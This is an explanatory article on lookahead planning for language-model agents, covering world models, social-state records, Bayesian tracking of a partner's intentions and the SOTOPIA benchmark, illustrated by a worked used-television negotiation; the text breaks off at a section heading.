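# Lookahead planning for language-model agents

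## Acting at once and looking ahead

In lookahead planning, an agent predicts what would follow from a possible action before deciding whether to take it. Chess programs have long done this by examining the possible replies to a move before playing it. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions such as clicking a link, sending a message or accepting an offer. The agent can act at once, or it can first predict the result of an action and use that prediction to choose. It might predict which page will appear next on a website, or how another person or program will react in a conversation or negotiation.

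At each turn, the program surrounding an agent of this kind gives the language model a text called the history, which contains the instructions, the goal and everything the agent has seen and done so far. The model writes the next action, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the history and starts the next turn. In an example from *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a model plays Sam, who wants Mia to come on a trip after she has already declined once. The input contains the scenario, Sam's profile and goal, whatever Sam can see of Mia's profile, and the conversation so far. The output is a type of action (speaking, a gesture or facial expression, a physical action, or leaving) and its content, such as the words "I totally understand!" This procedure doesn't require the model to predict Mia's answer.

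### The sale of a used television

Suppose a seller lists a used television for $200, and a language-model agent negotiates for a buyer. The buyer will pay at most $170, and the seller will accept no less than $140. Both know the listed price, but neither knows the other's limit. Any price from $140 to $170 is acceptable to both, though the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. They take turns speaking, and either can leave without a sale. Negotiation research used a similar setup before today's language models existed. *Show, Price and Negotiate* (2019) describes an early negotiating program with lookahead, in a setting where the listing price is public and the seller does not see the buyer's target.

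An agent that acts at once may well open with "I can offer 170 dollars", a polite and direct sentence that uses the limit given in its instructions. This is a poor opening because sellers tend to treat a first offer as a floor and ask for more, and the buyer can't raise its offer without exceeding its limit. OpenAI's GPT-4 made this mistake in the experiments of *SOTOPIA* (2023). Playing the buyer of a phone listed at 650 dollars, with a private target of 454, it sometimes opened at 454, and bargaining then pushed the price above the target. People in the same role opened at 400 and often settled below 454. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) reports a more basic mistake, in which web agents repeatedly bought a non-refundable flight ticket.

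It is less clear whether the model lacks the knowledge to foresee such results or has it but doesn't use it. *Web Agents with World Models* concludes from tests on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had no working model of how websites respond. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes the view that the knowledge is there but unused. When GPT-4o was asked to predict the outcome of each possible click before choosing one, the share of tasks completed on VisualWebArena, a set of 233 web tasks, rose from 17.6% to 23.6%. When the much smaller Qwen2-VL-7B made the predictions, the share was 17.2%, no better than acting at once. Training Qwen2-VL-7B on about three million recorded web interactions raised the share to 21.9%. So at least one large model from 2024 could make useful predictions but did not apply them unprompted,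 while a small one needed training to make them.

### Policy, world model, rollout, horizon, value

The vocabulary of lookahead comes from model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the model-based branch, it also learns how its surroundings respond, so it can simulate actions before taking them. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, traces the idea from a 1991 paper by Richard Sutton through the "world models" of David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) to current language agents.

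A **policy** is the rule that maps an agent's history $h$ to an action $a$, or to a probability for each action, often written $\pi(a \mid h)$. For an agent that acts at once, the policy is the language model with its prompt.

A **world model** takes a situation and a possible action and predicts what happens next. In symbols, this is $p(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability of the next situation $s'$ given the present situation $s$ and the action $a$. In classical reinforcement learning, the world model is a network that works on numbers. In a language-model agent, it is often a second model, or the same model with a second prompt, that writes the prediction in words. Gu and colleagues ask only for a short description of what the action would change. In the television sale, the world model might predict that an offer of 120 dollars will bring a counteroffer of 180, but it does not choose what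 to do. The acting model, the language model that proposes actions and makes the final choice, has to judge whether that counteroffer is good.

A **candidate action** is an action that the acting model has proposed but not yet taken, and a **rollout** is a simulated continuation after it. The **horizon** is the number of steps the rollout covers, where one step is the agent's action and the response to it. If the agent offers 120 and the simulation predicts a counteroffer of 180, the horizon is one. For a horizon of two, the simulation must also predict the agent's next offer, say 135, and the seller's response to that, and any of these predictions can be wrong.

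A **value estimate** is a number for how well things will turn out after an action. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models*, give the standard definition of the Q-value as the expected total reward after an action when the agent then continues under some fixed policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T \mid s, a, \pi\,]$$

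Here $r_1$ to $r_T$ are the rewards from now to the end of the interaction. In the television example, let the reward be the buyer's limit of 170 dollars minus the final price, or zero if there is no sale. If opening at 120 leads to a sale at 150 four times in five, and the seller walks away the fifth time, the value of that opening is 0.8 × 20 = 16 dollars. Opening at 170 has a value of zero at best. These values depend on the policy in the formula, so the same opening is worth less to an agent that bargains badly afterwards. Some lookahead methods do not compute a value. Foresee and Act, from *Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives the predicted situation back to the acting model as text and prompts it for a better action.

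### Reasoning aloud, real trials and simulated training data

Lookahead in the strict sense requires a definite candidate action, a prediction of what follows from it, and a chance for that prediction to change the choice. Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always include lookahead. It can contain a prediction ("if I offer 170, the seller will ask for more"), or it can simply restate the goal, recall the listed price and settle on a tone. The distinction is not sharp, since a model may carry out every step of lookahead within its own reasoning, but in practice agents can reason without looking ahead. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) studied agents that could call a world model as a tool at any time. Many seldom called it, even where it would have improved their foresight. Others called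 it but overrode the simulation with over-confident reasoning of their own, or simulated a single future and never compared alternatives.

An agent can also learn what an action leads to by taking it, looking at the result, and going back. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) does this on websites. To return to an earlier point, the agent resets the whole site to its starting state and repeats its steps from the beginning, because the browser's back button loses things like text already typed into a form. *WebOperator* (2025) attempts the return in a parallel browser tab and abandons it if the page no longer matches the one it recorded. With both methods, the agent sees real consequences instead of simulated ones, which is a large advantage, but the environment must be able to return to an earlier state. A test copy of a website can be reset, but the real site can't. Gu and colleagues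 point out that a single shop such as Amazon has many actions that can't be undone, such as submitting an order.

Simulation can also produce training data. In each training round, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 100 social tasks and ran ten simulated conversations on each. They kept the conversations in which GPT-4 rated the speaker's success highly and trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, on them. The trained agent then acts at once. Its training simulations covered other situations, whereas lookahead simulates the current one before the agent acts. One system can do both. Pham and colleagues train their world model on the results of repeated simulated conversations, and the acting model then queries it before each choice.

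### Other minds

When an agent clicks a button, the website's code determines the result. When it offers a seller 120 dollars, much of what determines the result is out of sight. A seller with a limit of 140 will probably make a counteroffer. One who has to clear the flat by tomorrow may accept, and one who paid 400 for the set last year may stop answering. All three look the same from the buyer's side. Pham and colleagues make this the starting point of their method: where partners have private goals, one action in one visible situation can draw several different replies. (A partner, here, is the other participant in an interaction, whether a person or a language model.)

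The seller also responds to what the offer seems to mean. "120, and I can collect it tonight" and "120, take it or leave it" name the same price, but the first suggests a serious buyer and the second may end the conversation. Chu and colleagues describe social situations as reflexive, meaning that participants' beliefs about the situation change it. If the seller thinks the buyer is desperate, the price goes up, whether or not the seller is right. Chu and colleagues also describe social life as normative, meaning that people hold each other to conventions. A buyer who agrees on 150 and then turns up with 130 has broken one. A useful prediction therefore has to cover what the seller will believe about the buyer as well as what the seller will say. Working out what others believe, want and intend is called theory of mind, and a world model that predicts these things as well as what others do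 is a **social world model**.

A buyer who has offered 170 cannot take it back. Even if the buyer apologizes or later offers 130, the seller has already heard the higher figure. The buyer also cannot restart the conversation or try different offers in parallel. Lookahead is attractive in conversation mainly because the buyer can simulate an offer and discard the simulation. But the same inability to go back makes the simulations hard to check, since the agent usually cannot find out how a seller would have responded to offers it never made.

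### The SOTOPIA benchmark

Researchers often test these methods in SOTOPIA, an environment in which two agents play characters with their own goals. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built it from 90 scenarios and 40 characters. The scenarios include sales, requests to share a blanket on a cold camping trip, and attempts to stop a partner from texting during a video call. Each scenario has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks. Both players see the scenario, but each sees only their own goal. How much they see of each other's profile depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see everything except secrets, and strangers see nothing. The players take turns for at most 20 turns, and on each turn a player can speak, gesture, do something physical, do nothing or leave.

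The sales among these tasks resemble the television sale, except that the limits of 140 and 170 dollars in the television sale are absolute. A SOTOPIA buyer or seller instead has a target price, with a penalty for doing significantly worse than it and a bonus for beating it.

After the conversation, a judge model, originally GPT-4, rates each player on seven dimensions, such as believability, the effect on the relationship and keeping secrets. Most lookahead experiments on SOTOPIA report the **goal score**, which rates from 0 to 10 how fully the player achieved its private goal. When models were playing, GPT-4's ratings matched human ratings best on this score, with a correlation of 0.71, against 0.22 for secrets. Where the two disagreed, GPT-4's rating was more often the higher one. The gap grew when Wang and colleagues trained an agent on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. On hard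 tasks, the trained agent got 5.71 from GPT-4 and 4.29 from people, while a GPT-4 agent without this training got 5.89 from GPT-4 and 5.25 from people. A method that only adds a prediction step before each action involves no such training, so its scores may not be inflated in this way.

Many papers use SOTOPIA-hard, a difficult subset of the benchmark. Its creators looked for tasks in which GPT-4's worst plausible result fell far below the best plausible result of any model, and used the top 20 in a study with human players. The judge gave GPT-4 a goal score of 4.85 with human partners, and gave people 5.95 with GPT-4 as their partner. Later papers count the hard tasks differently, with Wang and colleagues counting 14 hard scenarios among the 90 and *SOTOPIA-Ω* (2025) counting 70 hard tasks among the 450. These two figures agree, since 14 scenarios with five pairs of characters each make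 70 tasks.

The choice of partner also affects the score. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues found that a strong player does worse with a weak partner. In one task, the players had to find out whether they had a friend in common, and GPT-4 failed because its partner, Llama 2, kept ignoring the question. Experimenters therefore often fix the partner. Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran 100 conversations from SOTOPIA-hard, all with GPT-4o as the partner. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) also uses GPT-4o as the partner and runs every task twice to balance who speaks first. The difference between a goal score of 6 in one paper and 6.5 in another can therefore come from a different partner or a different judge. It is safer to compare an agent with lookahead to the same agent without it, in the same experiment.

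## The social state: what the simulation keeps track of

The transcript alone is a poor basis for predicting how the television seller will respond to an offer of 120 dollars, because it leaves out the seller's limit, reason for selling and opinion of the buyer. A social world model works on the **social state**, which records the setting, what each participant has observed and done, and each participant's mental state, meaning their beliefs, goals, intentions and feelings. An agent can copy the setting and the spoken words from its history, but it has to infer the seller's mental state and may get it wrong.

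### Several participants with partial views

In *Social World Models*, Zhou and colleagues start from the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical description of several decision-makers who each see only part of a shared situation. For $N$ participants it has these parts:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible situations, and $S_t$ is the situation at time $t$. "Markov" means that $S_t$ contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next.
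- $\mathcal{A} = \mathcal{A}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{A}_N$ is the set of possible combinations of actions, one action for each participant.
- $\mathcal{O} = \mathcal{O}_1 \times \dots \times \mathcal{O}_N$ is the same for observations.
- $T: \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A} \to \Delta(\mathcal{S})$ is the transition function. Given a situation and everyone's actions, it assigns a probability to each possible next situation. ($\Delta$ means "probability distributions over".)
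- $\Omega: \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{S} \to \Delta(\mathcal{O})$ is the observation function, which gives the probability of what each participant will observe.

Each participant also has a policy, which chooses actions based on that participant's own memory and latest observation. So the seller's policy has no direct access to $S_t$, which includes the buyer's limit of 170 dollars.

Zhou and colleagues define observations more broadly than usual, to include introspective ones as well as external ones. An external observation comes from outside the participant, as when the seller hears "120". An introspective observation is a participant's view of their own mind, such as the seller's annoyance at a low offer. Actions likewise include mental ones, such as recalling a memory or revising a belief.

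A social world model then makes two predictions:

$$p(A_t^{-i} \mid S_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t^{-i}, a_t^i)$$

Here $i$ is the participant doing the planning, in this case the buyer, and $a_t^i$ is the buyer's action at time $t$. The symbol $-i$ means everyone except $i$, so $A_t^{-i}$ is what the others do at time $t$. The left-hand formula is the probability of each thing the others might do, given the situation. The right-hand one is the probability of each next situation, given the present one and everyone's actions. Multiplying the two and adding up over everything the others might do gives an ordinary world model:

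$$p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, a_t^i) = \sum_{A_t^{-i}} p(A_t^{-i} \mid S_t)\; p(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t^{-i}, a_t^i)$$

Zhou and colleagues assume that participants act simultaneously, without knowing each other's choices, so the buyer's action is not an input to the prediction of what the others do. In a sale, people take turns, so the seller does nothing while the buyer makes an offer at time $t$. In the next situation, the seller has heard the offer, and predicting the others' actions from there gives the seller's reply.

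Zhou and colleagues use the framework as a guide to what the record should contain. They make both predictions by prompting a language model to write the next state, without a learned transition function. The result is a text describing one possible future, with no probability attached.

### One turn of the sale in S3AP

The format for these records is S3AP, short for Structured Social Simulation Analysis Protocol. A language model acting as a parser reads a story or conversation and writes one record per timestep in JSON, a text format with named fields. This is how the record might look at the moment when the buyer makes an offer:

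| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Timestep | 3 |
| State | The seller has listed a used television for $200. The buyer has asked whether it works, and the seller has said that it does. |
| Observations: buyer | Same as the state. Mental state: wants the television, will pay at most $170 and hopes to pay much less. |
| Observations: seller | Same as the state. Mental state: wants close to $200 and thinks the buyer is seriously interested. |
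| Actions: buyer | Offers $120 and collection tonight. |
| Actions: seller | None. |

The timestep can be a number or a short description of the moment. The state field describes the world before the actions in the same record. The observations field has an entry for each participant, and the parser can use special tags to show that a participant observed the whole state or the last action, without repeating it. Another tag marks mental states, which are the thoughts, beliefs and emotions that other participants cannot see. These go in the observations field because the formulation treats them as introspective observations. In the actions field, "none" means a participant does nothing at that timestep.

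A world model given this record and the offer would predict the record for timestep 4, in which the seller has heard "120", finds it low, thinks the buyer will go higher, and asks for 180. This one record contains both the seller's interpretation and reply, so it covers a horizon of one.

S3AP has no field for memory. If the seller mentioned at timestep 1 that the flat must be empty by Friday, and the record for timestep 3 leaves this out, the model has to find it in the earlier records. Zhou and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee accurate recall. A single S3AP record therefore does not strictly meet the Markov definition, and only the whole sequence of records can. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 100 studies, includes memory as one of three parts of the state, along with the physical environment and the observations.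 It places a person's beliefs and goals in memory.

### Five question-answering benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues first tested whether the record helps a model understand a story, without any lookahead. In a typical story, one character puts an object in a basket and leaves the room, and then someone else moves the object. The question is where the first character thinks it is. OpenAI's o3 wrote the S3AP records without seeing the questions. Seven models, including o3, then answered the questions twice, once from the story alone and once from the story with the record. The researchers prompted them to reason step by step both times.

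With the record, scores rose in 30 of 35 pairs of model and benchmark. The average gains differed a good deal:

| Benchmark | Material | Average gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANToM | 64 conversations that people join and leave | 11.1 | 7.4 to 14.8 |
| ParaToMi | 600 questions on reworded ToMi stories | 6.6 | 3.4 to 9.8 |
| ToMi | 600 questions on where a character thinks an object is | 5.2 | 1.3 to 9.1 |
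| MMToM-QA | 302 questions on the goals and beliefs of people looking for objects | 3.0 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| HiToM | 100 questions on beliefs about beliefs, in stories with deception | 2.2 | −0.8 to 5.4 |

The interval for HiToM includes zero, so the record may not help there. Three of the five declines were also on HiToM, each by 2 percentage points. The other two were small: GPT-4.1 fell by 0.3 points on MMToM-QA, and o3 fell on ToMi, where it already answered 99.8% of the questions correctly without a record.

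Some of the weaker models' gain from o3's records may have come from o3's stronger reasoning, but o1 also rose from 83.5% to 93.3% on ParaToMi with records it had written itself. A harder objection is that some of the gain may come from the hand-written rules the parser received for each benchmark, for example that characters in ToMi perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere. The answering prompt that Zhou and colleagues print has room only for the story, the record and the question, so the models without a record apparently had to work out these rules for themselves.

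Writing out the social information helps, but the JSON format itself seems to matter little. On 100 ParaToMi questions, GPT-4o answered 85 correctly without a record, 89 with the record as a bullet list, and 88 with the same fields in JSON. o1 answered 88, 92 and 91 correctly. A model also has to be able to use the information. In the Qwen3 family, the two largest models gained 13 and 14 points on ParaToMi, and the two smallest gained 1 and 2.

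Writing the record correctly is the difficult part. Zhou and colleagues examined 64 ParaToMi questions that o1 got wrong when it both wrote the record and answered. The record misrepresented the situation in 79.7% of them, the record was fine but the reasoning failed in 7.8%, and the rest were unclear. The researchers also corrected the records for 100 stories by hand and used GPT-5 to compare five models' records with the corrected ones. The models scored between 0.49 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, based mostly on whether they correctly recorded who had observed what. The stories are short and about moving objects around a house, so these scores are rather low for a method that negotiators might rely on.

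### Separate physical and mental updates

*Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) divides the state into a physical half and a mental half. The physical half covers objects, people's positions and visible behavior, spatial relations and the surroundings. The mental half has nine fields for each person (identity, beliefs, attention, goals, intentions, emotions, dispositions, norms and constraints), plus attitudes between people, their roles and the general atmosphere. Actions also have a physical and a mental side. In an offer, the physical side is the spoken words and the mental side is what they convey, such as eagerness or contempt.

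Two modules then predict the next state. The physical module receives both halves of the present state and the physical side of the action. It needs the mental half because what people want affects what they do next. It doesn't receive the meaning of the action, since an intention to comfort someone has no physical effect until a person speaks or gestures. The mental module receives both halves of the state and both sides of the action.

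Fei and Zhao tested this on 448 short scenes in text, images or video. For each scene, a model had to pick a person's most likely next action from six options. The scores below are averages over eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, on a scale to 100:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 63.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74.6 |
| Free-text notes on the state | 80.3 |
| Structured state, no simulation | 82.6 |
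| Full system, simulating all six options | 87.9 |
| Full system without the mental half | 75.8 |
| Full system without the physical half | 71.4 |
| Full system with the two halves predicted independently | 81.5 |

The small difference between free-text notes and a structured state fits the finding that bullets do as well as JSON. Removing the physical half of the state hurt performance more than removing the mental half, so a social state can't consist of mental states alone. Predicting the two halves independently lowered performance by 6.4 points and left the system slightly worse than one that simulated nothing, which suggests that a simulation whose parts don't fit together may be worse than none.

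Even the full system has a gap, because both modules work from the present state and neither uses the other's prediction. In an example from *SocialDreamer* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), one person presses a button that opens a door half the time, and another person watches. If one module draws the door's next position and a second module separately draws the watcher's next belief, the watcher is wrong about the door in half of the simulations. The same mismatch could produce a seller who accepts the offer while being furious about it. *SocialDreamer* avoids this by predicting the physical outcome first and then the mental states that fit it.

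They also point out a danger in recording everyone's mental state in one place. The buyer's record includes the buyer's own limit of 170 dollars. If the model that simulates the seller can read this, the simulated seller may hold out for exactly 170 dollars, which no real seller would know to do. Each simulated participant should therefore respond only to information it could have. S3AP lists each participant's observations separately, but this does not stop the model from using one participant's information when it simulates another. Fei and Zhao use a separate stage to filter the full state down to what one person can see, hear and infer.

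*Social World Model for Lifelong Social Intelligence* (Luo, 2026) divides interaction into five parts: setting, observation, mental state, action and dialogue. Unusually, it separates action from dialogue. The action is the strategic move, such as offering 120 dollars, and the dialogue is its wording. "120, and I can collect it tonight" and "120, take it or leave it" are the same action with different wordings. Without this separation, it is hard to tell after a bad result whether the agent chose the wrong price or expressed the right price rudely. Luo uses these records to produce training data for a small model, not for lookahead, but a planner could use the same distinction to keep a price and change only the wording.

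### A goal the partner never mentions

Suppose the seller has to clear the flat by tomorrow but doesn't say so. An S3AP record contains one description of the seller's mind, so if the parser writes "in no hurry", every prediction starts from that mistake. The simulation could instead keep several possible descriptions, each with a probability.

Xia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, do this for the partner's intentions. At the start of a conversation, GPT-4o reads the scenario, the characters' backgrounds and the agent's own goal, and proposes three to five intentions the partner might have. After each thing the partner says or does, GPT-4o estimates how likely that behavior would be under each intention, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities:

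$$B_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid \theta)\, B_t(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible intention, $B_t(\theta)$ is its probability at time $t$, and $o_{t+1}$ is the partner's new behavior. The sign $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the buyer starts with probabilities of 0.3 that the seller must sell at once, 0.5 that the seller is patient, and 0.2 that the seller is only finding out what the set is worth. The seller then asks, "Could you come tonight?" If a hurried seller would ask this with probability 0.6, a patient one with probability 0.1, and a curious one with probability 0.05, multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.18, 0.05 and 0.01. Rescaled, these become 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04, so the buyer now has good reason to suspect that the seller is in a hurry, even though the seller never said so.

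The method also measures how concentrated the probabilities are, from 0 when all intentions are equally likely to 1 when one is certain. In this example the measure rises from 0.06 to 0.39. When it is low, the prompt steers the agent towards questions that would clarify the partner's intention, and when it is high, towards pursuing its own goal.

On the 90 SOTOPIA scenarios, this raised the goal score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.71 to 7.32. When Xia and colleagues instead put the partner's true intention in the prompt, the same model scored 7.62. Averaged over all seven SOTOPIA dimensions, however, the model did better with probabilities (3.45) than with the true intention (3.38). They attribute this to uncertainty encouraging more exploratory behavior. On the 14 hard scenarios, using probabilities raised the goal score only from 5.90 to 5.93. Bayes' rule can also only shift probability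 among the intentions on the list, so if "must clear the flat" isn't one of the first three to five, no later evidence can add it.

Sun and colleagues attach probabilities to complete descriptions of the situation, including what each participant knows. In their example, Alice asks Bob to extend a deadline. The system first uses Bob's reply to update the probabilities of different accounts of what he was thinking before the request. It then uses these probabilities, along with what the reply itself changes, to estimate whether Bob is now willing to discuss an exception. In 90 conversations from SOTOPIA-hard, the full system had a goal score of 4.49. The score fell to 4.21 when the system discarded the old probabilities and rebuilt the state from the whole conversation at every turn, a modest drop given that the same model scored 3.44 when it acted immediately.

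### Lies and beliefs about beliefs

Suppose the seller falsely says, "Someone else has offered me 180." A social state can represent this by listing the statement under the seller's actions and the knowledge that there is no other bidder under the seller's mental state. Detecting the lie is harder. For HiToM, Zhou and colleagues told the parser that every character tends to lie and that what characters say doesn't affect what they themselves believe. Nobody can give a negotiating agent such a rule, because real sellers sometimes do have another offer.

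Assigning probabilities to whether a seller is honest helps only if honest and dishonest sellers behave differently. Both might well claim to have a bid of 180, so the claim hardly changes the odds. The buyer learns more by answering, "Then you should take it." A seller with a real bid can take it, while one who is bluffing is more likely to offer a lower price. An agent can plan this test only if its state includes both possibilities.

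The lie also depends on a belief about a belief, since the seller tells it hoping the buyer will believe the other bidder exists. Fei and Zhao write this as $\hat{m}^{j,(\ell)}_{t,\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the person whose view the model is taking, $j$ is the person they are thinking about, and $\ell$ is the number of layers. With the seller as $\epsilon$ and the buyer as $j$, the first layer is what the seller thinks the buyer believes or wants. The second is what the seller thinks the buyer thinks about the seller. S3AP has no such layers, so the parser has to put all of this into a sentence within the mental-state tag.

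It is hard to tell from the benchmarks whether that is enough. The gain was smallest on HiToM, which tests several layers of belief, but largest on FANToM, which also tests what one person thinks another believes. HiToM combines layered beliefs with deception and has only 100 questions, so its weak result could come from the layers, the deception or chance.

### Knowing the present and predicting the next state

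A forecast that the seller will ask for 180 can be wrong for two reasons. The record of the present may leave out something important, such as the seller being in a hurry. Or the world model may start from an accurate record and predict incorrectly what a patient seller does next.

Fei and Zhao measured both kinds of error in one system by replacing some of its output with correct versions written by annotators. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the system scored 90.7. Correcting the present state raised the score to 93.5, correcting the next states raised it to 94.2, and correcting both raised it to 95.8. People scored 98.5. Fei and Zhao conclude that predicting change is the main bottleneck, but correcting the next states added only 0.7 points more than correcting the present state, or about three of the 448 scenes. The result is compatible with Zhou and colleagues tracing 79.7% of errors to the record.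 Their questions asked what a character believes at the end of a story, so the model didn't have to predict a next state.

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, argue that simulation is a poor way to find out what an agent doesn't know about the present. Suppose a driver wants to change lanes but can't see the blind spot. A few simulations may all happen to contain an empty lane, whereas a driver asked directly what is in the blind spot would answer "unknown" and look first. Even many simulations can mislead, because they mix two kinds of uncertainty. If half of the simulated sellers accept 120 dollars, there may be two kinds of seller, hurried and patient, and the buyer could find out which one this is by asking "When do you need it gone?" Or the seller may not have decided yet, and asking wouldn't help.

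Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in text-based games, including one in which an agent must find and use household objects. They built a table listing where each object could be and the probability of each place. When the agent finds a drawer empty, the drawer's probability drops to zero and the others rise. Language models did better when they could query this table than when they had only a memory of what they had already seen. When some hiding places were more likely than others, models given the probabilities finished sooner than those given only the list of possible places, though both eventually completed about as many tasks. Combining the table with a simple check on whether an action was possible generally worked best. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the table used up all its moves looking for an egg in places like the fridge and the cupboards, but with the table it found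 the egg in the garbage can.

The table was accurate because Kumar and colleagues took the possible hiding places from the game's own code. There is no such source for a seller's reasons for selling, so a language model has to come up with both the reasons and their probabilities.

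## The basic loop: propose, predict, revise

An agent with a record of the social state still needs a procedure for using it. Zhou and colleagues built one of the simplest, Foresee and Act, on S3AP records.

### One turn, step by step

At each turn, Foresee and Act goes through three steps:

1. **Propose.** The acting model receives the present situation and its goal, and drafts one action.
2. **Predict.** The world model receives the present social state and the draft, and writes the next social state, including the partner's reply, as an S3AP record.
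3. **Revise.** The acting model receives the history, its own draft and the predicted state, and writes a refined action. The program carries out this refined action, and the real partner responds.

In symbols:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, g), \qquad \hat{s} = W(s, a), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s, a, \hat{s}, g)$$

Here $\pi$ is the acting model, $W$ is the world model, $s$ is the present state and $g$ is the goal. The draft is $a$, the predicted state is $\hat{s}$, and the refined action is $a'$. The $\sim$ means the acting model samples its output, so a second run could give a different draft. The simulation stops after one step, and at the next turn the loop starts again from what the partner actually said.

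The revision step uses a short prompt that names the character the model is playing and gives the history, the "intended action" and the "predicted mental states after you take the intended action". These are followed by an instruction to write a refined action that better achieves the character's goal.

This prompt tells the acting model to use the prediction and doesn't invite it to doubt it. It asks for a refined action without mentioning that the draft might already be fine, although the model can repeat the draft. It also asks only for the action's type and content, so GPT-4.1 has to go straight from the prediction to the new action, while reasoning models such as o1 and o3 can still think before they answer.

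### The loop in the television sale

Suppose the buyer's acting model drafts "I can offer 170 dollars." The world model might then predict this record:

| Field | Predicted content |
|---|---|
| State | The buyer has offered $170 for the television. |
| Observations: seller | Has heard the offer. Mental state: pleased, and thinks that a buyer who opens this high can pay more. |
| Actions: seller | Says, "Make it 190 and it's yours." |

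From this prediction, the acting model can work out that the draft would use up the whole budget and still leave a gap of 20 dollars. It writes a new message: "Would you take 120? I can collect it tonight." The program sends that instead of the draft, so the seller never sees the figure of 170.

However, the world model predicted the seller's reaction to an offer of 170, and the agent sent an offer of 120, which was never simulated. The acting model had to infer that a lower offer would go better. That is a reasonable guess here, but some sellers would stop answering at 120.

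A wrong prediction can also spoil a good draft. Suppose the acting model had initially drafted the offer of 120 and the world model had wrongly predicted that the seller would leave in anger. The acting model might then raise the offer to 160 and pay at least ten dollars too much to a seller who would have settled for 150.

### Revising one draft or choosing among several

Foresee and Act uses **revision**, in which the acting model drafts a single action and then rewrites it. In **selection**, the acting model drafts several candidate actions, the world model predicts what follows from each, and the agent takes one of them unchanged. People often picture lookahead as selection, like a chess program that tries several moves and plays the best one. Foresee and Act is easy to misread this way because its description mentions simulating a "candidate action", which suggests that there are others.

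Pham and colleagues have the acting model select from several candidate actions. It first samples up to four, using a setting that makes its answers vary. The program drops invalid and duplicate actions, and the world model predicts the consequences of each remaining one. The acting model then picks one of the candidates that pass a filter, and the program executes it unchanged. If every prediction is in an unusable format, the acting model chooses without predictions.

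Sun and colleagues combine the two procedures. Their system simulates several candidates, gives each a value, and then writes one final action that may borrow from all of them. In tasks with a fixed set of actions, it takes the best candidate.

| | Foresee and Act | Pham and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Revision | Selection | Both |
| Drafts per turn | One | Up to four | Several |
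| What the agent does | A rewritten draft | One of the drafts, unchanged | A new action based on the drafts |
| Can the action be new? | Yes | No | Yes, except where the task fixes the options |
| Has the world model simulated it? | Only if the draft stays the same | Yes, unless the predictions fail | Yes, but not always before the agent decides on it |

Revision can produce an action that wasn't among the proposed candidates. If the world model predicts that the seller will worry about how long the sale will take, the acting model can add "I can collect it tonight", which no draft contained. However, the agent then sends a message whose consequences it hasn't simulated, and the procedure doesn't prevent that message from being worse than the draft.

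Selection cannot go beyond the candidates. If $a_1$ to $a_K$ are the candidates, $a^{*}$ is the one the agent takes, and $Q$ is the true value of an action, then

$$Q(a^{*}) \le \max_{k} Q(a_k)$$

however good the predictions are. The loss has a limit too, because the worst the agent can do is take the worst candidate.

For the same reason, the candidates have to differ. Suppose the buyer's acting model draws offers of 120, 135 and 170 dollars. In the earlier calculation, opening at 120 was worth 16 dollars and opening at 170 was worth nothing. If opening at 135 leads to a sale at 155 nine times in ten, it is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.50 dollars. Picking one of the three at random is worth 9.83 dollars on average, so perfect predictions would add a little over 6 dollars. If all three candidates were instead polite ways of offering 170, they would all be worth nothing, and even a perfect world model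 couldn't improve the result.

Prediction errors also do less harm when the candidates differ. If the estimated values are off by 5 dollars either way, the agent can still tell the opening at 120 from the one at 170. It can't reliably tell 120 from 135, but choosing wrongly between those two costs only 2.50 dollars.

A language model asked the same question four times may give much the same answer each time, so getting different candidates takes some care. The filter that Pham and colleagues use compares the text of the actions, among other things, so two wordings of the same offer would both get through. For part of their training data, they went further and asked for two ordinary proposals, a third with a minimal edit that would change the consequences, and a fourth that made a different trade-off. In the television sale, the last two might be "120, and I can collect it tonight" and "150,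 if you deliver it".

Combining selection and revision doesn't by itself solve the problem of unsimulated actions. If the final action differs from the drafts, the system from Sun and colleagues runs a fresh prediction for it before the agent acts. The system can then compare the partner's real reply with the replies it expected, and update its picture of the partner. A prediction of how the seller would react to 170 wouldn't help with this if the buyer offered 120. But the agent doesn't use the fresh prediction to reconsider the action. A more cautious design would simulate the rewritten message and send it only if it looked better than the draft, which amounts to selection between two candidates.

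### From N rounds to one

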